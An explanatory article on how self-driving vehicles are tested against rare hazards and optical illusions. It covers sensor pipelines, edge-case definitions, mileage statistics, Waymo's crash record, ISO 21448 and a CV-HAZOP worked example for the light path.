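# Testing self-driving vehicles against rare hazards and optical illusions

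## How a vehicle perceives the road, and what counts as an edge case

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and software to detect what is on the road, predict how it will move, and steer and brake accordingly. Engineers train much of that software on recorded driving, then test it before and after release. The hardest part of testing is covering situations that nobody listed in advance. Some are odd events, such as a vehicle on fire in the road. Others are optical illusions, such as a stop sign reflected in a shop window, a photograph of cyclists on the back of a van, or a mirage that looks like water on hot asphalt.

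### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). Regulators use the same scale. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road-safety regulator, classes Levels 1 and 2 as driver-assistance systems, in which the human must stay fully engaged in driving. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can control both at once. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the people on board are passengers and don't have to be ready to take over,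 provided the vehicle stays within its limits.

The automation level describes the role that the design gives the human, even if the human doesn't perform it. As SAE International points out, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. Product names can make a system's level unclear. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of "L2++" products, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in which the car drives the entire trip while a person watches. These are still driver-assistance systems, however capable they are. The difference matters to an evaluator because the same perception mistake has different consequences when a person is supposed to catch it than in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's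 seat. Tests of driver assistance therefore need to include the person.

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, started in Austin, Texas, inside a fixed map boundary and widened it in stages as its data came in, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The domain determines part of what to test, because a system has to cope with hazards inside the domain and recognise when it is about to leave it. But a domain such as "city streets, dry, up to 50 km/h" specifies almost nothing about what might turn up on those streets.

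### From sensor to brake

Suppose a truck with an automated driving system comes up behind a traffic jam on a motorway. Waymo (2021) used roughly this case to explain its technology. Camera and radar data reveal the slow traffic from far off, the truck begins to decelerate, and detailed lidar data refines the response as the gap closes. Detecting traffic from far off gives the truck more time to respond. Suppose it is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and a stationary queue is 300 metres ahead, or 12 seconds away. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, the truck needs v²/2a = 625/4, or about 156 metres, to stop. That leaves 144 metres, just under six seconds, for the system to detect the queue and respond.

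The three main sensors measure different things. A camera records colour, lettering and brake lights, but its picture is flat, so software has to work out distance. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional "point cloud" from their reflections, so it measures distance directly and works in the dark. Radar uses reflected radio waves to find the distance, speed and size of objects, and Waymo relies on it in severe weather (Waymo, 2026).

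Each sensor also has blind spots. In MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors*, Danny Atsmon, chief executive of the simulation company Cognata, said that lidar cannot sense glass, radar senses mainly metal, and images can fool a camera. Lidar also cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. Atsmon's description of radar is now dated, since Waymo's imaging radar tracks pedestrians too, but the case for combining sensors is still that they tend to fail in different situations. Tesla disagrees that the combination is necessary and uses only cameras in its robotaxis, arguing that enough training data can make up for the missing sensors at a fraction of the cost.

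In the classical design, separate programs then handle the data in sequence. Nebot and Berrio Perez set out the steps:

1. Localisation combines sensor readings with a map to establish where the vehicle is.
2. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity, and marks the drivable area, often called free space.
3. Prediction forecasts where the other road users will go over the next several seconds.
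4. Planning chooses a path and speed that are safe and comfortable.
5. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

For the truck, perception should produce something like "stationary vehicles, own lane, 300 metres" and mark the free space as ending there. The planner's only information about the road comes from this description, so even a flawless planner will hold the truck's speed if the queue is missing from it, and will brake unnecessarily if it includes a queue that does not exist.

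The connections between these programs are also a weakness. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and that a planner may receive delayed or simplified information that lacks useful detail. Many companies have responded by adopting end-to-end learning. In its purest form, one neural network converts sensor data into steering and acceleration, and training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the driving. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

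"End-to-end" now covers more than that, though. Guan and colleagues observe that many current systems keep objects, maps and predictions inside the network, but count as end-to-end because training shapes all of these around the final driving plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design of this kind. Training signals run through the whole model, but the model still outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Waymo told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the rival designs closer than the public argument suggests.

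If a system represents objects explicitly, an evaluator can check whether the perception system detected the queue, and so tell a perception failure from a planning failure. With a pure end-to-end network, the evaluator may have only the vehicle's braking to judge from.

A scenario is a described sequence of road, weather, traffic and events in which a system is tested. The description might begin "truck at 90 km/h, low sun, stationary queue beyond a bend". A closed-loop test runs the scenario so that the vehicle's own actions change what it senses next. An open-loop test instead feeds the system a recording and compares its intended path with what the original driver did. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens that to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. If the truck's software starts braking a second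 late in an open-loop test, the next frame still shows the view from the original truck, which braked on time, and the delay registers as a modest error in position. In a closed-loop test, the truck travels another 25 metres at full speed before braking, and the software has to continue from there.

### What counts as an edge case

People use "edge case" in at least three senses. In the press it usually means something rare; Tech Brew (2026), for example, explained that edge cases are difficult "because they’re unlikely to happen". In general engineering it means something extreme, such as a value at its maximum or a condition on the boundary between two behaviours. Strictly, a "corner case" is two or more such extremes at once, although many authors use the terms interchangeably. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long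 Tail of Safety* for a third sense, in which an edge case is anything under-represented in, or missing from, the system's training data.

His main reason is that how rare something seems to people has no bearing on how the software will behave. High-visibility vests are an everyday sight, but a company that keeps its data-collection cars away from roadworks will have few examples in its training set. Koopman's own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. He also objects when companies and their supporters publicly dismiss an incident as rare. A vehicle must still handle a rare event that can kill someone, and the many kinds of rare event together carry a risk too large to ignore.

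Koopman illustrates the idea with a plot of training points in two clusters, one for dry roads and one for wet. Point A, perhaps a damp road after rain, falls between them, and the system might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Point B, perhaps a frozen or flooded road, lies so far outside both clusters that the training offers no basis for any response. More data may help in either case once someone knows what is missing.

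His other example is harder to fix because it involves only people, poles and stop signs, which any decent training set contains. In the first scene, a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign. The vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and go. In the second, a construction worker holds a pole with the same sign on it. The vehicle should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The scenes differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Other clues are unreliable, because the worker may not be wearing high-visibility clothing and the roadworks may be out of sight round a corner. A hundred ordinary features form 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. Most of these combinations will never matter, but it is not obvious in advance which ones will.

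Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, express a similar idea mathematically. Let P be the distribution of the training data, x a sensor reading and y its correct label. The reading is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning the training data contains almost nothing like it. They distinguish an unfamiliar object in a familiar-looking scene, such as an aeroplane on a city street, from a change that affects the whole image, such as fog. They also illustrate a problem with lists of examples. One earlier scheme classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams.

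The training-data definition also has problems. No two camera images are identical, so "almost nothing like it" depends on how one measures likeness, and an outside evaluator seldom has the training data to compare against. Koopman also stretches the term when he writes that any mistake by an automated vehicle, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. This makes the claim impossible to refute and gives a tester nothing to look for beforehand. It is also hard to reconcile with a case that Schmidt and colleagues treat separately, in which a child may run out from behind a parked car. That danger can be familiar from training and still remain, because the child is not visible in the image. Testers can instead use the narrower claim that thin training data predicts trouble.

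### Illusions and the two errors they cause

An optical illusion, for a vehicle, is a real pattern of light that causes its perception software to output something false about the road or the objects on it, such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead" when no cyclist is there. No component has broken; a dirty lens or a dead sensor is a different problem with different tests. In the image that MIT Technology Review published, the camera had accurately recorded the back of a van, but the recognition software labelled the cyclists pictured on it as real ones.

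People can't reliably tell by looking which patterns will do this, and few would mistake the van's artwork for cyclists. Lidar is also at risk because it works with light, and Waymo says it built its latest lidar to avoid problems such as distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs. An illusion can be common and still be an edge case. Shimmer over hot asphalt may appear on a road every summer afternoon, yet be missing from a system's data if its engineers collected that data in winter.

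An illusion can make a vehicle react to something that isn't there, such as a printed image of a cyclist, or miss something that is. MIT Technology Review describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to distinguish a truck trailer from a bright sky, and the car hit the trailer. Braking unnecessarily is also dangerous, because a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind.

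Reducing one tends to increase the other because the software works with degrees of confidence. It scores each patch of road by how strongly the data suggests an obstacle, and the vehicle brakes when the score passes a threshold. (Schmidt and colleagues use a rule of the same form to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.) In an invented example, harmless patches score 0 on average and real obstacles score 4, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

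| Brake when the score exceeds | Real obstacles missed | Harmless patches braked for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 16% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires scores that better distinguish hazards from non-hazards. Adding the scores of a second, equally good sensor with independent errors would lower both error rates at the midpoint threshold from 2.3% to about 0.23%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once. If the vehicle instead brakes whenever either sensor passes its own threshold of 2, misses fall to 0.05% but false braking rises to 4.5%. Requiring both sensors to pass their thresholds swaps those two rates.

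No threshold can separate a good illusion from the real object. If a printed cyclist scores 4, the same as a real one, any threshold that ignores the picture will ignore real cyclists at the same rate. The system needs a measurement that differs between the two. In Waymo's example, the camera image shows a stop sign, and lidar helps to identify it as a reflection in a storefront or an advertisement on the back of a bus. A camera-only system has to find the difference in the images, for instance by detecting that the printed cyclists never move relative to the van.

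## Why test mileage cannot cover rare situations

The most direct way to learn whether a vehicle can handle printed images of cyclists and reflections of stop signs is to drive it on public roads until it encounters them. Every developer does some of this, but it takes too many miles, as a short calculation shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has covered N miles without a certain event, such as a fatal crash. If the event's true rate is p per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all N is (1 − p)^N. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−pN). By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where

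e^(−pN) = 0.05, so pN = ln 20 ≈ 3.

If a vehicle drives N miles without an event, the event rate is below about 3/N per mile at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Three million event-free miles therefore support only a claim of less than one event per million miles. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/N.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the US research institute RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that it is no worse than human drivers, a vehicle would have to drive about 275 million miles (3.0 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate between about 1.1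 and 1.4 since 2014, which would lower the requirement to between 214 and 272 million miles.

Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the vehicle needs 435 million miles to support the same claim. A vehicle twice as safe as the average human driver would still average 1.5 deaths per 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of completing that distance without one.

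Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate, or to show that it beats human drivers by a given margin. All results below are for 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
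| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that the safer fleet is safer than human drivers. Smaller improvements take far more miles to detect. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a large fleet could drive the miles needed to measure them within a few years.

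These calculations rest on assumptions that real test programmes break. Lorenzo Strigini, a computer scientist quoted in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), pointed out that the argument requires the system and the way people use it to stay the same. No developer leaves its software unchanged for twelve years, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count. The test miles must also resemble the conditions the vehicles will later drive in, since 275 million miles in dry suburbs would not show how they perform in snow. The formula also treats miles as independent and allows at most one failure per mile, although one crash can kill several people.

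The benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. The rate also includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release. They said developers would have to add other methods, such as simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

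### How many hazards share the risk

Developers look for the cause of each test failure and correct it, a cycle that Koopman calls "drive/fail/fix" in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If every failure leads to a repair, the risk should fall as test miles increase. How fast it falls depends on how many kinds of hazard the risk is spread over.

Let hazard type i turn up at a rate of p_i per mile, and suppose the vehicle fails the first time it meets a type and never again. After T miles, the chance that it has still not met type i is e^(−p_i·T), by the same reasoning as before. The failure rate that remains is, on average,

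R(T) = Σ p_i · e^(−p_i·T).

Two hypothetical vehicles both start out failing once per million miles. The first has 10 weaknesses and meets each one once per 10 million miles. After 30 million miles, p_i·T is 3 for each weakness. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, about 5% of the risk is left, and the vehicle fails roughly once in 20 million miles.

The second vehicle has 100,000 weaknesses, and it meets each one once per 100 billion miles. After the same 30 million miles, the expected number of encounters with each weakness, p_i·T, is only 0.0003, so 99.97% of the risk is left. Its engineers have made about 30 repairs, three times as many as the first team, but the improvement is too small to measure. Cutting the risk to 5% would take 300 billion miles, about a tenth of what all American drivers cover in a year.

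| How one failure per million miles divides up | Risk left after 30 million miles | Risk left after 1 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 equally common types | 5% | practically 0 |
| 100 equally common types | 74% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 equally common types | 99.97% | 99% |
| Half from 5 types, half from 50,000 | 52% | 49.5% |

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared the second and third rows after a billion test miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, the vehicle has met each one about ten times and, with luck, the engineers have fixed them all. If there are 100,000, it has met 1% of them, and fixing those has increased the average distance between failures from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

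The bottom row is probably closest to what a developer would experience. The first 30 million miles nearly halve the failure rate, but the next 970 million lower it by only another three percentage points. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the rare cases together still make up much of the total. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would badly overestimate how safe its vehicles would become.

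In his more recent essay on the long tail, Koopman compares the problem to learning about the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly contain no grand prize winner, even though that is the outcome people care about most. Driving data lacks the worst crashes for the same reason.

Nobody has measured how heavy the tail of driving hazards is, and Koopman's 2018 slide marks the heavy tail with a question mark, but there are good reasons to suspect that it is heavy. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the long-tail problem to the rarity of dangerous events together with the huge number of variables in a driving scene that can combine to produce one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown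 hazards could cost more than any developer can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that substantial risk may remain after deployment.

The best reply to the heavy-tail argument is that a learned system may generalise, so that training on one oddly shaped vehicle helps it to recognise others. The formula assumes that each repair removes only one type of hazard. If every repair dealt with 100 related types, the 100,000 types would behave like 1,000, and a billion miles would leave 37% of the risk instead of 99%. An evaluator can check how well a given system generalises by repairing one hazard and then testing the system on related ones.

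Other assumptions in the formula are also too favorable to the developer, namely that engineers notice every failure, including those that happened to cause no harm, and that every repair works. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes faulty behavior harder to remove, though he calls this speculation. New hazards also keep appearing as roads and vehicles change.

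### Estimating how much is still unseen

A developer cannot calculate R(T) directly, because it doesn't know how many types exist or how often each one occurs. It can estimate R(T) from its own log with the Good-Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out while breaking the Enigma codes. The estimate is the number of types that appear in the log exactly once, divided by the miles driven.

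This estimate has a short derivation. The chance of meeting type i exactly once in T miles is p_i·T·e^(−p_i·T). Summing over all types gives the expected number of types met once, and dividing that by T gives Σ p_i·e^(−p_i·T), which is R(T). The usual version counts observations instead of miles. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) gives it as the number of outcomes seen once divided by the sample size, and notes that it requires no assumptions about the form of the underlying population.

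This method gives different estimates for the two vehicles above. After 30 million miles, each has met a hazard about 30 times. The first vehicle has met each of its 10 hazard types three times on average, and only one or two types appear in its log exactly once, so it should meet about 0.05 new types per million miles. The second vehicle has met 30 different types once each, so its estimate is one new type per million miles. The estimates differ because the first vehicle's hazards are mostly repeats.

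This estimate works only if the log records every encounter with a hazard, including those the vehicle now handles well. If engineers log only failures and successfully fix each one, no type of hazard appears in the log twice, and the estimate stays high however much progress the team has made.

The estimate is also unreliable in small samples. *Forking* (2026) points out that it always equals one after a single observation, because the only type seen has been seen once. A short log in which no type appears exactly once gives an estimate of zero, but this does not guarantee that no unseen types remain. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) adds a safety margin of (2√2 + √3)·√(ln(3/β)/N), where N is the number of observations and 1 − β is the required confidence. At 95% confidence, the margin after 10,000 recorded encounters is still about nine percentage points, which is far too wide for a claim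 about deadly hazards.

Larger samples can mislead too. *Forking* tested the estimate on text by predicting how often a short run of words would continue in a way it had not before. The predictions closely tracked the changes in novelty but were 6% to 14% too low.

The main weakness of estimating unseen hazards from the types that appear only once in a driving log is that the fleet's future roads differ from its past ones. A summer log from Phoenix can show that few surprises remain there in summer, but it contains no information about ice. The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the log. Grouping all pedestrians in unusual clothing together hides the types seen only once, while giving each costume its own category makes every sighting a new type. Evaluators should therefore fix the categories before looking at the count. The estimate also gives a harmless stop for a plastic bag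 the same weight as a failure to see a child, so a separate estimate for dangerous types is useful.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

RAND imagined a test fleet of 100 cars. Waymo now publishes results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. That is about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Chance alone could not plausibly explain that gap.

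Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that applied this method to 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the analysis found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers.

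Outside researchers have since reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They excluded those that were not real crashes, took place off public roads or happened under manual control, then judged from the remaining accounts whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

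The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS arrive at 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers on Waymo's figures and 76% fewer on the IIHS figures, so the exact percentage is not settled.

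Newer cars might also explain some of the difference, since robotaxis have modern safety equipment and the average car does not. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that included a benchmark of recent models to account for this. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers overall, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

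Some criticisms are harder to answer:

- About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone involved and that airbag crashes have fallen just as much.
- The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say plainly that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe".
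- Waymo pools all its software versions, so the record describes a mixture of past systems and not the release now on the road.
- Analysts whom Quartz (2026) cites note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
- Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that crash rates for its competitors are therefore impossible to calculate.

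*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This fits Waymo's results, but crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, so the comparison doesn't establish whether any company's cars crash less often.

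It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles do not settle this, even though the total is close to RAND's 275 million, because the rule of three requires a record without deaths and a system that doesn't change, and RAND's national death rate is the wrong benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and does not report them separately. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes and would have a 33% chance of having none.

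### What an average says about one hazard

Unlike any list of tests, a fleet's crash rate includes every hazard the cars met, weighted by how often they met it, even hazards no engineer had thought of. That average is the right number for someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi across Phoenix tonight, and Waymo's is very good.

The same averaging hides individual hazards. An illusion that a car encounters once in 50 million miles, and that causes an injury every time, would add 0.02 crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67. Over all 271 million miles, that is five or six crashes out of about 183, while chance alone could move the total by about 25 in either direction. The fleet average could not reveal such a flaw, so a company with an excellent record can still face a recall over one kind of scene.

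Unnecessary braking, one of the two errors that illusions cause, should lead to more cars running into the back of the robotaxi. Waymo reports 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, its smallest improvement in any of the injury categories. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of each other's, although the margin of error just includes no difference. So if the cars brake for things that aren't there, they don't do it often enough to be hit from behind more than human drivers are. But these crash rates don't show how the cars respond to any particular shadow or reflection.

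For a single hazard, the rule of three still applies, with encounters in place of miles. If a vehicle has met an illusion n times and never failed, the chance that it fails on any one encounter is below about 3/n. An illusion that occurs once in 10 million miles would have appeared about 27 times in Waymo's record. Even if the cars had handled it every time, their failure rate could still be as high as 11%. In practice the evidence is weaker, because somebody would have to count the encounters in the recordings. If the cars have never met the illusion, n is zero and the miles set no limit on the failure rate.

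Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 encounters, or 3 billion miles of ordinary driving. Engineers can stage 300 encounters on a test track or in simulation, where techniques such as importance sampling also make rare events occur more often than they do on the road. The staged runs have to vary in light, distance and speed as real encounters would; otherwise they only repeat the same test. Engineers also cannot stage an illusion that nobody has thought of.

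## Finding hazards to put on the test list

The main guide to finding hazards that nobody has listed is the international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022). It covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. It assumes that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended, but an illusion can make such a vehicle unsafe.

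ISO 21448 covers driver assistance and emergency braking as well as automated driving systems. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a poster that an attacker designs to fool cars may fall under another standard, even if an ordinary advertisement would affect the camera in the same way.

### Known, unknown and hazardous

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they can cause dangerous behaviour. The goal is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3 (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The examples in this table are illustrative.

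| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a clear, dry road | Area 2: low sun that has already hidden a red light in testing |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd cloud that the software would ignore | Area 3: an illusion nobody on the team has thought of |

"Known" means known to the developers and evaluators. A scenario leaves area 3 once somebody has written it down and found that it is dangerous, and it reaches area 1 if engineers then fix the problem. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates layouts in a simulator and flags one as area 3 whenever the navigation software breaks a safety limit. But each flag moves a scenario out of area 3 and into area 2. A hundred flags would show that area 3 used to contain at least a hundred scenarios, but not how many are left.

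The evaluator looks for triggering conditions, which are features of the scene that cause unsafe behaviour even though nothing has broken. ISO pairs each one with the weakness it exposes, such as software that cannot tell a reflection from an object. The search can run in either direction. Working forwards, an evaluator might start with a glass shopfront in bright sun, consider how the software could interpret it, and conclude that the car might brake for a stop sign that isn't there.

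In a backward search, the evaluator starts with a dangerous behaviour, such as not slowing for a stationary lorry, and asks what false output would allow it. For example, the system might report free space that extends past the lorry. The evaluator then lists scenes that could produce that output, such as a trailer as bright as the sky behind it. A backward search is easier to manage because a vehicle can steer, brake or accelerate wrongly in a limited number of ways, while the list of odd scenes is endless. It still requires someone to know which scenes produce which outputs.

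### Candidates from sensor physics

One way to find those scenes is to start from how each sensor works. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) does this with physical models of radar, lidar and cameras. The radar models include echoes that bounce off the road surface, and the lidar models include reflections from raindrops. The three camera models cover objects that block the view, loss of contrast, and overexposure.

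Testers can use physics to predict a hazard on a road that no test car has visited, but only if somebody writes the relevant model. None of the three camera models covers the bending of light in air that causes mirages. Testers also can't use physics to predict mistakes about meaning, such as taking the cyclists printed on the van for real ones.

The association evaluates systems only on events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It wants developers to collect unforeseeable but preventable events and use them to improve later systems. Limiting the scope this way is reasonable for a pass-or-fail test, which cannot fairly include events that nobody foresaw, but an evaluator looking for missing hazards needs a wider scope.

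### Guide words for computer vision

Chemical engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s and developed hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP. A team takes each part of a plant, lists its parameters, and combines each parameter with a fixed set of guide words. In a valve example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), combining "flow" with "too much" prompts the team to ask what could cause excess flow and what would happen next. The paper notes that the standard guide words don't fit the tasks of an automated vehicle, so they need adapting.

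Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the hazard and operability (HAZOP) method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They followed light from its source, through the air or another medium, to the objects in the scene and into the camera, whose output the algorithm processes. They described these stages with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each parameter, which gave 884 combinations. At least three of them covered each stage, and the work took a year. It produced 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings. In one entry, a reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected, and the hazard is "Mirrored scene taken for real".

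Six vision experts then used the list to check existing test data. They picked out 289 entries that mattered for stereo vision, which works out distance from two camera views, and looked for them in three widely used image sets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, with 76 of the hazards, or about 26%. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three sets.

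The hazards also affected performance, with six stereo algorithms making 1.05 to 2.23 times as many errors in the areas the experts had marked as in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the result. These algorithms are now old, and the ratios may not hold for current neural networks.

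In the KITTI data, reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials also disturbed the laser scanner that was supposed to supply the correct distances. This is a concern for current vehicles that use lidar to check their cameras, because both sensors could fail at once. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, 2023) later considered the two sensors together.

### A worked example: the light path

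CV-HAZOP describes the medium by its transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. An evaluator could add a parameter called "light path", meaning the route light takes from an object to the camera. The designers presumably assumed that light arrives in a straight line, by one route, at a brightness the sensor can record. Applying three guide words to this parameter produces six candidates for the test list.

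| Guide word | Interpretation | Cause on the road | Possible false output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other than | The light bends | Warm air over hot asphalt (a mirage) | Water on a dry road |
| Other than | The light bends | A raindrop on the windscreen | A car in the wrong lane |
| More | Too much light arrives | Low sun straight ahead (glare) | No signal where there is a red light |
| More | Light arrives by two routes | Brake lights reflected in a wet road | Two vehicles instead of one |
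| Reversed | The image is a mirror image | A glass shopfront | A car coming out of a side street that doesn't exist |
| Reversed | The image is a mirror image | The polished back of a tanker | Open road where the tanker is |

These interpretations are necessarily loose. Zendel and colleagues define "reverse" as the logical opposite of what the designers intended, and give the example of a light source that casts a shadow. An analyst who stuck to that definition might never think of mirrors. The published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers some of the same effects under other entries. It lists refraction under "as well as" combined with transparency, with the risk that "The object appears to be displaced". An analyst would still need to know what hot roads look like to connect that phrase with a mirage.

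Each of the six rows needs more detail before it can be used as a test. For the shopfront, the evaluator would need to add where it stands, where the real car is, how the vehicle might respond and why that would be dangerous. For example, a glass shopfront could stand on the outside of a bend while a real car approaches from behind. The vehicle might brake hard for the car's reflection, risking a rear-end collision. If the operational design domain contains no such bends, the evaluator can postpone this test until the domain expands.

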